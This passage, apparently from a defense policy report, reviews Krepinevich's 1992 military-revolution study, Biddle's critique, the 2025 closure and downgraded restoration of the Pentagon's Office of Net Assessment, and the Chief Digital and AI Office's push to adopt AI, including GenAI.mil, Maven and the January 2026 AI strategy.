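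Krepinevich was furthest off about how wars would end. He expected armed forces to strike an enemy's most important targets all at once, and perhaps to cripple a state without first defeating its army, though he doubted that such strikes would be decisive between two advanced powers if the defender's networks survived. Russia has fired missiles and drones at Ukrainian power stations and cities for years without forcing a surrender, and the fighting on the ground has moved from rapid advances in 2022 to positional warfare. CSBA suggested a better comparison in 2010, taken from the analyst John Stillion. Railways, the telegraph and rifled artillery gave Prussia a quick victory over France in 1870, but by 1914 both sides had mastered industrial war and ended up fighting from trenches.

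The predictions about the sea have been more accurate. Krepinevich wrote that weaker states would try to deny the sea to others rather than control it themselves. They would lay sensors and mines in coastal waters and straits and cover them with aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. One of his examples was the Persian Gulf. By 2010 China had built long-range radars to find American carriers and was testing a version of its DF-21 ballistic missile to hit them. It has since fielded that missile and the longer-range DF-26, which can reach Guam. China has not fired either at a warship in combat, so it is still uncertain whether they would keep American carriers away from Taiwan. The evidence from the Black Sea is firmer. In April 2022 Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles fired from the shore. It later used missiles and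 explosive boats to drive most of the fleet's larger ships out of their base in Crimea.

Conflict with Iran has provided evidence for two of Krepinevich's predictions. He had suggested that stealth aircraft based in the United States, together with long-range munitions, might lead future attacks. In June 2025 American B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iranian nuclear sites while a submarine fired cruise missiles. He had also expected weaker states to find ways of hurting the United States, and in 2010 CSBA warned that Iran's missiles and mines could one day affect the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed to the challenges that Iran's drones had recently posed for American and Gulf forces. As in Ukraine, these weapons were cheaper than the ones that planners worried about most in the 1990s.

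The study was poor at identifying future rivals. Krepinevich listed Germany and Japan first among the countries that could compete if they chose to, with Russia and France as possible additions. He placed China in the next group, which might compete in significant ways in about ten years. Neither Germany nor Japan went on to compete. CNAS praises ONA's early attention to China, but this study shows little of it.

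Krepinevich also listed what he called "sunset systems", which he expected to become less central to war.

| System | What Krepinevich expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | A supporting role, with long-range fire doing most of the destruction | Drones have eroded the tank's role in Ukraine, but both armies still use tanks |
| Manned aircraft | Drones and long-range missiles would take over many strikes | Drones have taken over many strikes, but the United States still plans to buy more than 2,000 F-35 fighters |
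| Large surface warships | Carriers would matter less, and some ships would become floating missile stores | The US Navy still builds its main fleets around carriers |
| Large satellites | Small, numerous and quickly replaceable satellites would be safer | Ukraine's forces communicate through thousands of small commercial satellites |

### Biddle and the case against a revolution

The best-known critic of these ideas is Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that battles depend mainly on force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. He held that by 1918 armies had learned how to survive modern firepower. They spread out, used cover, moved in small groups while other troops fired at the enemy to keep them under cover, and held reserves well back. In his account, armies that can fight this way have coped with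 each new generation of weapons, while the rest have become more vulnerable. On this view, the Gulf War showed what American weapons could do to a badly trained army that made serious mistakes, but is much weaker evidence of what they would do to a good one.

Biddle's argument challenges the comparison with the 1920s. He maintains that none of the definitions proposed by believers in military revolutions picks out a single revolutionary period since 1918, which would rule out even the German victories of 1939 to 1942. CSBA correctly replied that he reaches this result only by leaving out nuclear weapons, but that does not help Krepinevich much, since his study was about conventional war. A better reply is that the two men agree on a good deal, including that technology alone does not decide wars. They differ over whether the methods of 1918 still work when the enemy can see small groups of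 soldiers moving miles behind the front.

Analysts disagree about whether the war in Ukraine shows such a revolution. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, accepted that the American military would have to keep adapting, but argued that the war made a weaker case for drastic change than many assumed. He has pointed out that armies in the world wars also lost most of their tanks within a year, or even a few days, and went on using them. He was writing before drones reached their present numbers, and the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2026 that the trends in Ukraine, taken together, do amount to a revolution in military affairs. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, disagrees. It describes drones mainly as substitutes for capabilities that the two armies lack, and notes that they have produced a stalemate.

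Part of this dispute is about definitions. Both armies in Ukraine have become much more lethal, which amounts to a revolution if greater lethality is enough. Krepinevich's scheme allows for this, because he counted the American Civil War as a period of revolutionary change even though neither side gained a major advantage. But the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* defines a revolution as a large gain in effectiveness over a particular adversary, and a stalemate does not meet that standard. A secretary of defense would care more about a gain over an adversary, because an increase in lethality on both sides can leave him no closer to winning.

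The same article by Biddle also lists six inventions that he found people had announced too early as revolutions: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. In "Cavalry to Computer", a 1994 article in *The National Interest*, Krepinevich counted as many as ten real revolutions since the fourteenth century, which is still fewer than two a century. The Pentagon's 2026 announcement that AI will redefine warfare is a kind of claim that has often been wrong.

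### Transformation and insurgency

Critics also blame the idea for some expensive mistakes. In the mid-1990s Admiral William Owens, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that by about 2015 American commanders would have nearly perfect information about everything observable in an area 200 nautical miles on each side, large enough to cover North Korea. After Rumsfeld returned as secretary in 2001, "transformation" became official policy. The Army planned a family of light vehicles, called Future Combat Systems, that would rely on speed, information and active defenses instead of heavy armor. In April 2009 Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling the vehicles, after years of close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had made him doubt that better information could replace armor.

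Defenders of the 1992 study can point out that it did not recommend any of this. Krepinevich wrote that his findings did not require major changes in the near term, and he warned against buying a whole high-technology force that the next wave of inventions would make obsolete. In a memo of May 1994, reprinted in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall called the revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture" and wanted 10 to 20 years of experiments.

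I think this defense only partly succeeds, because the study also listed large armored operations as something to de-emphasize, and in 2002 Krepinevich himself credited the study with leading to calls for transformation.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, a force built to find and destroy tanks had trouble with insurgents who looked like civilians. Krepinevich had expected guerrilla war and terrorism to remain the most common kinds of conflict, and he described a "Streetfighter State" that would hide its forces in cities, take hostages, accept heavy losses and drag the war out until Americans tired of it. Watts calls this prescient, but adds that most of the Pentagon's analysis and war games in the 1990s dealt with an equal opponent armed with long-range weapons. Krepinevich contributed to this gap by writing that a detailed look at unconventional war was beyond the scope of his study.

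It is reasonable to answer that he was forecasting how capable armies would fight, and that Washington's choice of wars was a separate matter. But the secretary learned a good deal from the study about how American power would grow and much less about what opponents would do to get around it.

### Applying the method to AI

The most useful part of the study for assessing AI may be a short passage in which Krepinevich sorted past revolutions by who gained from them. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to adapt and neither gained much. In 1940, only Germany had made the right choices, and it won a decisive military advantage. The United States and Japan both mastered aircraft carriers. Nuclear weapons were the exception, because their value was so obvious that every country with the need and the means quickly began to compete.

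An assessor could ask whether AGI would be more like the tank or the atom bomb. If its military uses were as unclear as the tank's were in 1920, rivals might spend years working out how to use it, and the country with the best experiments would gain the most. If its value were as obvious as the atom bomb's, the race to build it would matter more and there would be little time to experiment. Rivals' spending and secrecy would give some indication of which case they expected.

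Several of ONA's methods would carry over to assessing AI with little change. Soviet officers understood the importance of American weapons before most Americans did, and Chinese officers now write at length about "intelligentized" warfare, or war shaped by AI, so reading them closely would be a good place to start. Krepinevich's questions about experimental units, officers' careers and small purchases also apply to AI systems. He predicted that commercial companies would increasingly develop the important technologies first, and worried that a foreign supplier might use American dependence on its technology to exercise a "technological veto" over American operations. With AGI the supplier might well be an American company, but the secretary of defense would still depend on a technology that his department did not make.

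Evidence for a similar assessment of AI would be much harder to find. In 1992 Krepinevich was writing about weapons already used in combat. The US Air Force had dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and more than 5,100 of them were direct hits. After the Gulf War, a Pentagon advisory board estimated that a ton of guided munitions did the work of 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. The tenfold improvement he wrote about could be compared with these measurements.

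AGI has no battlefield record. Armed forces already use narrower AI to guide drones and pick out targets. Mandle (2026), writing for the Army War College, argues that drones have not yet caused a revolution but that fully autonomous ones might. An assessor would still learn little from better drones about a system that could plan a campaign, run an army's logistics or design new weapons. War games could help, but the players would first have to invent the system's abilities, and the result would depend heavily on those assumptions.

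The slow spread of precision strike may also be a poor guide to how quickly AGI would spread. Other countries had less need for precision strike than the United States did, and they found it hard to build. Almost any government would have some use for AGI. A rival that stole a model, or trained one of similar quality, might close the technical gap within months, but it could take as long to fit the model into its armed forces as the Americans took to link their sensors to their missiles. The country that built AGI first could then lose its technical lead quickly but keep its military lead for longer.

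The speed of the change is harder to predict. In the interwar cases people did all the work of adapting, and officers took about twenty years to write doctrine, argue over it, train units and wait for promotion. Krepinevich hoped that computer simulations would speed this up by letting forces test new organizations before creating them. AGI could go much further by drafting doctrine and testing it in thousands of simulated battles, but commanders would still have to trust the results, and somebody would have to build the ships and train the crews. The repeated delays since 1992 are a reason to expect slow change, but the technology involved could do very little of the work of adoption.

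## The closing and partial return of the Office of Net Assessment

James Baker, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, became ONA's second director on May 13, 2015, four months after Marshall retired, and stayed for almost ten years, until Hegseth closed the office. During those years AI went from a research subject to one of the Pentagon's main concerns, so if ONA ever made a serious assessment of AI, it probably did so under Baker.

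### Baker and nearer threats

According to Breaking Defense, the Washington Post reported at the time that Ashton Carter, who had become secretary of defense that February, was interested in assessments of near-term threats as well as the long-range studies the office was known for. The Independent describes the same report more strongly, saying that Carter wanted to change the office's focus to more immediate concerns. Most defense officials in 2015 would have placed AGI decades away, if they thought about it at all. Baker still had room to study it if he was only adding near-term work, but it would have been one of the first subjects dropped if he was replacing the long-range studies. Narrower uses of AI, such as picking out targets in drone video, would have fitted either plan.

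Others besides Carter wanted ONA to focus on the nearer term. Some critics had complained that it too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

Baker was at least well prepared to deal with AI. He had master's degrees in electrical engineering and in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex activities efficiently.

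### What the office studied on AI

Outside researchers wrote most of ONA's studies, so a complete list of its contracts would show how much Baker spent on AI and whom he paid. In January 2020 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa and the office's most persistent critic, asked it for a list of every contract from the previous five years, with titles and costs. In a letter to Hegseth five years later, Grassley (2025) wrote that the office had still not answered his requests in full. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the contracts that happen to have become public. These are a poor sample of the office's interests, since the best known of them drew attention because of the contractor's other work for the FBI.

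One link between ONA and AI is the Third Offset Strategy, which Hagel announced in November 2014 and his deputy, Robert Work, led. Work hoped that AI and autonomous systems would restore an American advantage that China and Russia were eroding with their own guided weapons. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary by Yang Zi of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, lists support for this strategy among ONA's achievements but doesn't describe what the office contributed. Even a large contribution to this plan for using American AI would not necessarily have involved asking whether a rival's AI could defeat it.

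Grassley's best-known complaint is that ONA had not produced a net assessment since 2007. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, took off around 2012, so if Grassley's claim is literally true, the office never produced a net assessment of modern AI, whatever studies it commissioned.

Grassley's source is good, because Baker himself acknowledged the gap in a deposition, but Grassley has described the gap inconsistently. In a Senate speech of July 2020, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), he said that the office had not performed any *annual* net assessments since 2007. In a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general that December, Grassley (2020) dropped the word "annual". He left it out again in a speech of February 2022, printed in the Congressional Record under the title *Office of Net Assessment*, in which he said that the director had made the admission in 2018.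 The difference matters because an office could skip a yearly document and still assess particular rivalries.

ONA went on comparing American and Chinese forces after 2007. Its work on Air-Sea Battle, which dates from around 2010, required studying both sides. The concept called for a "blinding campaign" in which stealthy bombers and submarines would knock out China's long-range radars before a larger naval assault. But Air-Sea Battle was a way of fighting a war, and Marshall had wanted a net assessment to be a diagnosis. Grassley may therefore have been right that the office had drifted from its original product.

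Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that many of the office's products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. If Baker had written an assessment of Chinese AI for Carter alone, it might have left no public trace. The lack of a famous ONA study on AI, comparable to the 1992 one on precision weapons, is therefore only weak evidence that the office neglected the subject. (The 1992 study also became famous mostly after the fact.)

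The Defense Department loosened the office's written duties midway through Baker's tenure. According to Grassley, when the department replaced the 2009 directive on April 14, 2020, it removed the word "shall" from the passage that had required ONA to produce net assessments and broadened the scope of the office's research to "research" in general. He called this an effort to cover up past failures, since it came after he had begun his inquiry. A more charitable reading is that officials were making the directive match what the office already did.

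The revised directive made it easier for Baker to pay for, say, a forecast of AI progress that had nothing to do with China. It also made it harder to fault him under its terms if nobody then made the comparison with China. The revision could not change Section 904, the 2014 law that requires the secretary to maintain an organization for net assessments.

### The memorandum of March 13, 2025

In his memo, Hegseth ordered the office closed, using the word "disestablishing", and promised to build another. He gave separate instructions for the staff, the contracts and the replacement.

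The Pentagon's director of administration was to move all civilian employees to "mission critical positions" elsewhere in the department. Military staff would return to their services for new postings. The department's top acquisition official was to ensure that contracting officers ended every contract awarded for ONA. The deputy secretary, a post Feinberg took up that month, had 30 days, until April 12, to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities.

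Nobody on the staff lost a government job, but dispersing them did more damage than you would expect from moving so few people. A dozen people can cover long-range competition only if they work together, keep their files and have money for outside specialists. Cancelling the contracts also stopped studies that were under way. Breaking Defense expected the cancellations to affect a number of Washington think tanks and research organizations.

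Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges" while keeping the department accountable and efficient. He added that the department still wanted forward-looking strategic assessments. That evening, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported a statement from Parnell that the office would return in line with the department's strategic priorities. He did not explain how its new mission would differ from the old one.

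Two of these phrases fit poorly with the reason for having a net assessment office. Most of the department already works on pressing challenges, and Marshall's office existed to look further ahead. An office that compares American strengths with a rival's will also sometimes have to report that the secretary's priorities are wrong, even though every office should serve those priorities in some sense.

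The promise to rebuild was also legally useful, whether or not Hegseth intended it to be. He could reorganize the office, but closing it for good would have left the department without the organization that section 904 requires. The official history of the closure describes it as an "administrative action", the kind of step a secretary can take alone and a later secretary can reverse.

### Grassley, Halper and the inspector general

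The case for closing the office rests largely on Grassley's six years of inquiries into its contracts, which began with Stefan Halper, a professor who wrote studies for ONA. Halper was also an FBI informant who, in the months before the 2016 election, questioned two advisers to Trump's campaign, Carter Page and George Papadopoulos. In January 2019 Grassley asked the department's inspector general whether ONA had used contracts to support partisan politics or other improper or wasteful activities. He also asked who had approved Halper's contracts between 2012 and 2017, what Halper had been required to do and what he had done, according to the inspector general's reply that July (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2019).

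The inspector general found that Halper had not documented the research behind four studies worth $1 million, according to The Washington Times (2019). The largest contract, for $411,575, covered two studies of China's economy, and he signed it on September 26, 2016, six weeks before the election. But RealClearInvestigations (2019), which is unsympathetic to Halper, notes that the inspector general did not address his dealings with Page and Papadopoulos, or whether he was a spy. The findings support a charge that the office was careless in its contracting, but they do little to settle the political charge.

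Both sides have cited the dates of Halper's contracts. Eliot Wilson, a former British parliamentary official, pointed out in The Hill's *Eliminating the Pentagon's think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025) that much of Halper's funding came before Trump was a candidate, but the biggest contract came at the height of the campaign. That contract covered China's economy, an ordinary subject for ONA.

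Grassley also took up reports that some of the people Halper named as sources denied contributing to his work. Baker repeatedly told him that Halper's studies were "high quality" and met the terms of the contract. The denials and Baker's statement could both be true, since a contract that doesn't require a researcher to document his interviews is easy to satisfy. Such a contract would be a worse problem for ONA than one dishonest contractor, because a small office that buys most of its research has to be able to check it.

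According to Grassley, the inspector general found that the problems went beyond Halper. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had made similar complaints about its contracting. ONA later accused him of mishandling sensitive data, and he was suspended without pay. His lawyer said the department had destroyed him for speaking up.

A second review, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022), found that neither ONA's staff nor Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon agency that handled its contracting, had administered contracts according to federal and departmental rules. This weakens the audit as an argument for closing ONA, because the closure did not address the failures at Washington Headquarters Services, and the ordinary remedy for bad contract administration is to improve it.

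Grassley's broader argument was that the office was poor value for money. He calculated that its budget had averaged roughly $17 million a year from fiscal 2007 to 2019, with a low of about $9 million in 2014. That comes to about $220 million over 13 years for an office that, by his account, had never produced a net assessment. Halper's contracts were about 1 percent of what the office would have spent from 2012 to 2017 at that average rate, so the argument about the missing assessments matters much more than the argument about Halper.

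In February 2025, five weeks before the closure, Sen. Chuck Grassley asked Hegseth in a letter how many formal net assessments ONA had completed since 2007 and whether its purpose was still necessary. *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse at DOD's Office of Net Assessment*, the press release issued with the letter, called the office's performance "consistently wayward". Grassley later welcomed the closure in a statement that called the office "wasteful and ineffective". In another release, carried by Capitol Releases, his staff said the office had spent millions of dollars on projects unrelated to its mission.

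That last charge is hard to judge, because long-range research rarely looks relevant at the time. A study of Chinese demography might be a waste of money, or it might turn out to explain how many soldiers China can recruit in 2045. Somebody would have to read the studies to tell, and Grassley did not have a full list of their titles.

### The case against closing it

Defenders of ONA mostly argued that the timing was bad. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who now runs CSBA, said the period looked a lot like the Cold War, and the department was "doing away with an office that for decades helped senior leaders navigate that conflict". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the closure shortsighted. Krepinevich, in a Foreign Affairs article that CNAS excerpted, doubted the promise to rebuild and thought the memo meant that ONA would cease to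 exist as an autonomous center for strategic thinking.

He accurately called the office's $20 million research budget "budget dust". The Pentagon, at about $850 billion a year, spends that much roughly every 12 minutes, so savings alone cannot explain the closure. But even a small budget can be badly spent, and Grassley's complaint was about what the department got for the money.

Yang, at RSIS, made the most detailed case against the closing. He predicted that the department would turn to short-term goals, and that Americans, with less expertise on how Chinese leaders think, would be more likely to misjudge them and escalate by accident. He expected China to keep funding its own institutions for long-range assessment. He also argued that dispersing the staff would remove a group of independent analysts just as the government was becoming more politicized, so those who remained might tailor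 their findings to please the president.

The fourth is the strongest of these because it does not depend on ONA having been right about China. Any secretary benefits from having a few people whose careers do not depend on agreeing with him. The second is weaker. The intelligence agencies also study Chinese leaders, with far more people, so closing an office of a dozen would not leave the department ignorant of Beijing's thinking. The department would lose the comparison with American forces. Yang's conclusion that the closure was "a major win for China" goes well beyond his evidence.

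Some of the office's defenders also had a stake in it, as former ONA staff or as heads of CSBA, which had done work for the office. Yang and Wilson had no such connection. Wilson added that Britain had copied the office in 2020 by setting up the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge.

Yang and Wilson both suspected a political motive. Their evidence is a social media post by the Pentagon's rapid-response account, which after the closure praised the end of an office "linked to the Russian collusion hoax". The post is stronger evidence than the usual speculation about motives because the department published it, but it does not show that Halper was the main reason. Hegseth had been looking for spending cuts, he openly preferred offices with a direct connection to combat, and Grassley had given him a list of the office's failings. The official explanation included none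 of the complaints about Halper.

### What came back in October

On October 24, 2025, more than six months after the rebuilding plan was due, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The restored office reportedly had a smaller budget. Because most of the old budget had gone to contractors, a cut would fall mainly on outside research.

How much the downgrade matters depends on whom the new head reports to, because section 904 requires the head to report directly to the secretary. If the new head answers to an under secretary, Hegseth has come close to doing what Congress had legislated against. If the head still answers to the secretary but has lost rank, staff and money, the change may be legal but leave the office with much less influence. Marshall's experience suggests that a formal line to the secretary gives the office little influence unless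 the secretary is interested in its work, and that such interest could make up for a low place on the organization chart.

It is much less clear what Hegseth wants the restored office to study, or whether that includes AI. Parnell's statements from March can be read two ways. AI is plainly among the department's priorities, so an office rebuilt to serve those priorities could well be asked to study it. But Hegseth may only want to know how to adopt AI faster, which would leave out whether a rival's AGI could defeat the United States despite faster adoption.

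### Why the official list still shows it as closed

The Pentagon's own reference book, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which the department's historians keep up to date, shows no sign of the office's return. The June 2026 edition lists the director of net assessment in a chapter on "Former and Disestablished Positions". The entry records that Hegseth disestablished both the office and the director's post on March 13, 2025, and names Baker as the last director. The list of current officials includes the heads of small bodies such as the Strategic Capabilities Office, but no director of net assessment. The Department of Defense edition of July 2026 still had the post in the same chapter.

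This need not contradict the Post's report. The historians list positions and their holders, and say their book is not comprehensive. They describe the old director as a "principal staff assistant", the Pentagon's term for an official who advises the secretary and deputy secretary directly. If the head of the restored office has a lower rank, the old position no longer exists, even though an office with the same name does.

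Another entry in the same chapter supports this explanation. On October 16, 2025, eight days before the Post's story, Hegseth demoted the position of assistant to the secretary for privacy, civil liberties and transparency, whose holder was also a principal staff assistant. The historians moved the position to the chapter on former positions and listed the acting holder's term as ending that day. They evidently use the chapter for posts that have lost rank as well as for ones that no longer exist.

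The historians may simply have missed the restoration, or Hegseth may not have appointed a director, which would have left them no name to list. The department's records are also inconsistent, since its list of directives still included the one that assigns duties to the abolished post.

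## The Chief Digital and AI Office and its focus on adoption

The Chief Digital and AI Office has fared much better lately than the Office of Net Assessment. More than a million people have used its best-known product, its software has helped to run a war, and Hegseth has repeatedly told it to move faster. It also sees far more of current AI than ONA's dozen analysts ever did. A defense secretary who wanted to know what a rival's AGI would mean might well ask this office first, so it matters what the office has been ordered to do.

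### Four organizations become one

In June 2018 the Defense Department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its chief information officer. The center coordinated AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and worked on practical problems the services shared, such as predicting when equipment would break down and organizing disaster relief.

On December 8, 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered the merger that created the new office. According to the DoD Inspector General (2024), it combined the center with three other organizations: the Office of Advancing Analytics, which ran a large data platform called Advana; the Chief Data Officer; and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists. The new office began work by February 1, 2022.

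Only one of the four had been an AI office. The others dealt with data and software, which made sense if the main obstacle to using AI was that the department's data sat in thousands of separate systems. A February 2022 memo directed the CDAO to lead strategy and policy for data and AI, remove barriers to adoption, build shared digital infrastructure, spread proven tools, and send help in a crisis. "Strategy" meant the department's own plan for using the technology. None of these functions involved comparing the United States with other countries.

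Hicks had the office report directly to her and later said she wanted an "empowered" CDAO. Its head became a principal staff assistant, the same standing ONA's director had.

### The move under the research chief

Feinberg ended that arrangement in August 2025, five months after Hegseth closed ONA. He put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. Feinberg wrote in his memo that the change would make one official responsible for AI strategy, development and use, connect research more closely with deployment, and clarify who had to maintain and fund the big AI platforms.

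Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the joint center's first director, thought the reasons hardly mattered. When the Pentagon takes an office away from the secretary or deputy secretary, he said, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority." The Congressional Research Service also quotes supporters of the move, who called the result "a powerful innovation engine". The office says Feinberg moved it to speed up the adoption of AI across the department.

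So far, the evidence on delivery favors the supporters. The office launched GenAI.mil, its most widely used product, within months of the move. The office also does not appear to be neglected. Under the strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, monthly progress reports on its main projects go to Feinberg, the deputy secretary, as well as to Michael. Any part of the department that refuses to give the CDAO data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can take the matter to Feinberg.

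But Shanahan's objection applies more to giving advice than to delivering tools. A new chatbot is just as useful when an under secretary oversees its release, whereas an unwelcome judgment about the department's AI programs would now have to pass through the official who runs many of them. Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that he had consolidated the CDAO and five other organizations under his leadership, including DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military (hearing transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

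The Defense Innovation Unit had reported to the research chief before. Senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence", and in the NDAA for fiscal 2024 Congress required the unit's director to report to the secretary "without intervening authority". Whatever Michael's consolidation meant in practice, the unit's new head will report directly to Hegseth, according to a source quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*. Congress has given the CDAO no such guarantee, though the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility. A guarantee would help, but perhaps not much, since Hegseth dispersed ONA's staff even though Section 904 uses the same three words about net assessment.

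### What the office counts

Before the renaming, the CDAO described itself on its website as responsible for "accelerating DoW [Department of War] adoption of data, analytics, and artificial intelligence (AI)". It listed its approach under the headings of speed, focus and trust. The timeline of achievements on the same page is a better guide to what the office values. The entries for 2026 included a million users for GenAI.mil, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts, and a project with Special Operations Command that took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days.

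GenAI.mil is a website where the department's military, civilian and contract staff can use commercial AI models on sensitive but unclassified material. In December 2025, about 80,000 of the department's people were using commercial AI tools. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, reported over 1.2 million GenAI.mil users on May 14, 2026, and Michael put the number at 1.4 million five days later. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported 1.5 million by June. That was about 43 percent of a workforce of 3.5 million, or half of the three million figure that Hegseth and Michael prefer.

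Forty million prompts from a million people is about 40 each since the site opened, but the totals don't show whether everyone used it a little or a few people used it constantly. Stanley said that more than 30,000 people had received training, roughly one user in 40. Michael's favorite example of the benefits is paperwork. He said that drafting a mandatory report to Congress might have taken 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used the site to write its best report in five years. Rogelberg was not convinced that anybody had checked the quality of such work.

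Saving 195 hours on a report is useful when Congress asks for about 1,400 reports a year. But this kind of gain matters least to a military revolution, because it speeds up existing staff work and a rival with an ordinary commercial model could do the same.

The stronger evidence comes from the war with Iran. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, concentrated on Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that began in February 2026. The office's main contribution was the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines intelligence, maps and targeting in one display for commanders. Stanley wrote that Maven and the office's data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Maven had more than 50,000 users, including the president. Coordinating targets across the Middle East took hours instead of weeks.

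He also explained how the office had got there. Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow effort to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Engineers thought software could scan the video and alert the analysts when something appeared. The software worked, but it did not help much at first, because the analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens and a pile of PowerPoint slides. The project improved when the engineers sat with the analysts and built the tools around how they made decisions.

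This is a small-scale example of the argument Krepinevich made in 1992. The office fielded new technology and found that it did little until people reorganized their work around it, so adoption involves more than purchasing.

Stanley's figures, 13,000 targets and a shorter time to coordinate them, still measure activity. They don't show how much of the result came from AI, or whether hitting targets faster brought the war closer to an end on American terms. Iran also had nothing like the same system, so nobody yet knows what happens when both sides have one, as was true of precision weapons in 1991.

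### Agreements with AI companies

The office does not build the most advanced models, and Stanley argued that it should not try. By his figures, American AI laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025, and private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion. The department's role is to contract quickly, which it can now do in as little as 45 days for some agreements, and to offer what companies lack, such as data from real operations.

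In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their AI tools in its operations. Michael told the senators that the systems would run on classified networks and that all eight companies had accepted the department's condition that it may use the models for any lawful purpose.

According to Michael, Anthropic's contract prohibited the department from using its models to manage battles, develop weapons, direct missile interceptions or target an enemy's military infrastructure. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, which required its own offices to stop using the models. Two Democrats on the subcommittee, Elissa Slotkin and Gary Peters, objected that the United States should not exclude one of its leading AI companies from a race that everyone wanted to win. Michael answered that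 a company was no use to people fighting a war if it could shut off its system when it disliked how the military used it.

His worry closely resembles Krepinevich's expectation that a foreign supplier might one day hold a "technological veto" over American operations. It also shows how AGI could become an issue for the department through a contract dispute. If one of these companies built AGI first, the company's terms of use and the department's relations with its managers could matter as much as anything the Chinese armed forces did. The dispute with Anthropic was still before the courts in October 2026.

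### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued as a memorandum on January 9 (Department of War, 2026) is the fullest statement of the office's current orders. He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and the CDAO to start with seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to find, test and spread new ways of fighting with and against AI |
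| Agent Network | Warfighting | Use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own, to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Build faster AI-driven simulations to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" whose results are easier to interpret |
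| GenAI.mil | Administration | Put leading AI models in the hands of three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely |

The deadlines were short. Within 30 days, each service, command and defense agency had to name at least three projects of its own to follow these seven and give the CDAO a catalog of its data. The services and commands also had to appoint someone to lead on AI in that time. The CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models. The department's contracting officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put the "any lawful use" condition into AI contracts. The seven projects had six months to demonstrate something to their intended users. Hegseth also set a standing target of putting the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release.

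Most of this concerns the pace of delivery, but some of it concerns how the military fights. Hegseth wrote that an AI-first force had to redesign its methods as if today's AI had existed when they were first created, and he made the new AI leads responsible for developing concepts for fighting alongside the technology. He asked the Joint Staff for a quarterly report on the services' progress. Krepinevich would have recognized the approach. Ender's Foundry could be useful for a net assessment, since ONA relied heavily on war games and never had simulations that ran at this speed.

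The strategy gives no argument for its main premises. Hegseth opened by asserting that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He cited an executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan, which are statements of policy, but no study, war game or intelligence estimate. The memo has a classified annex, but he described it as a list of special initiatives to accelerate. Supporting analysis may exist somewhere in the department. In 1992, by contrast, ONA circulated a long study of the military revolution before anyone based policy on the idea, and two years later Marshall still called it a hypothesis.

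The claim could well be right, since AI has advanced quickly and the war in Ukraine has shown that drones and software can change how armies fight. But the evidence does not support a timeline as precise as "the next decade", and the strategy does not distinguish a change that favors the United States from one that makes both sides more lethal without giving either an advantage.

Hegseth attracted more attention by telling the department in the memo to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, so a reader from that field will see a decision to deploy models that might not do what commanders want. Hegseth did not define the term, and he may have been telling officials not to wait until every office agreed, since elsewhere in the memo he used "align" for making one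 policy consistent with another.

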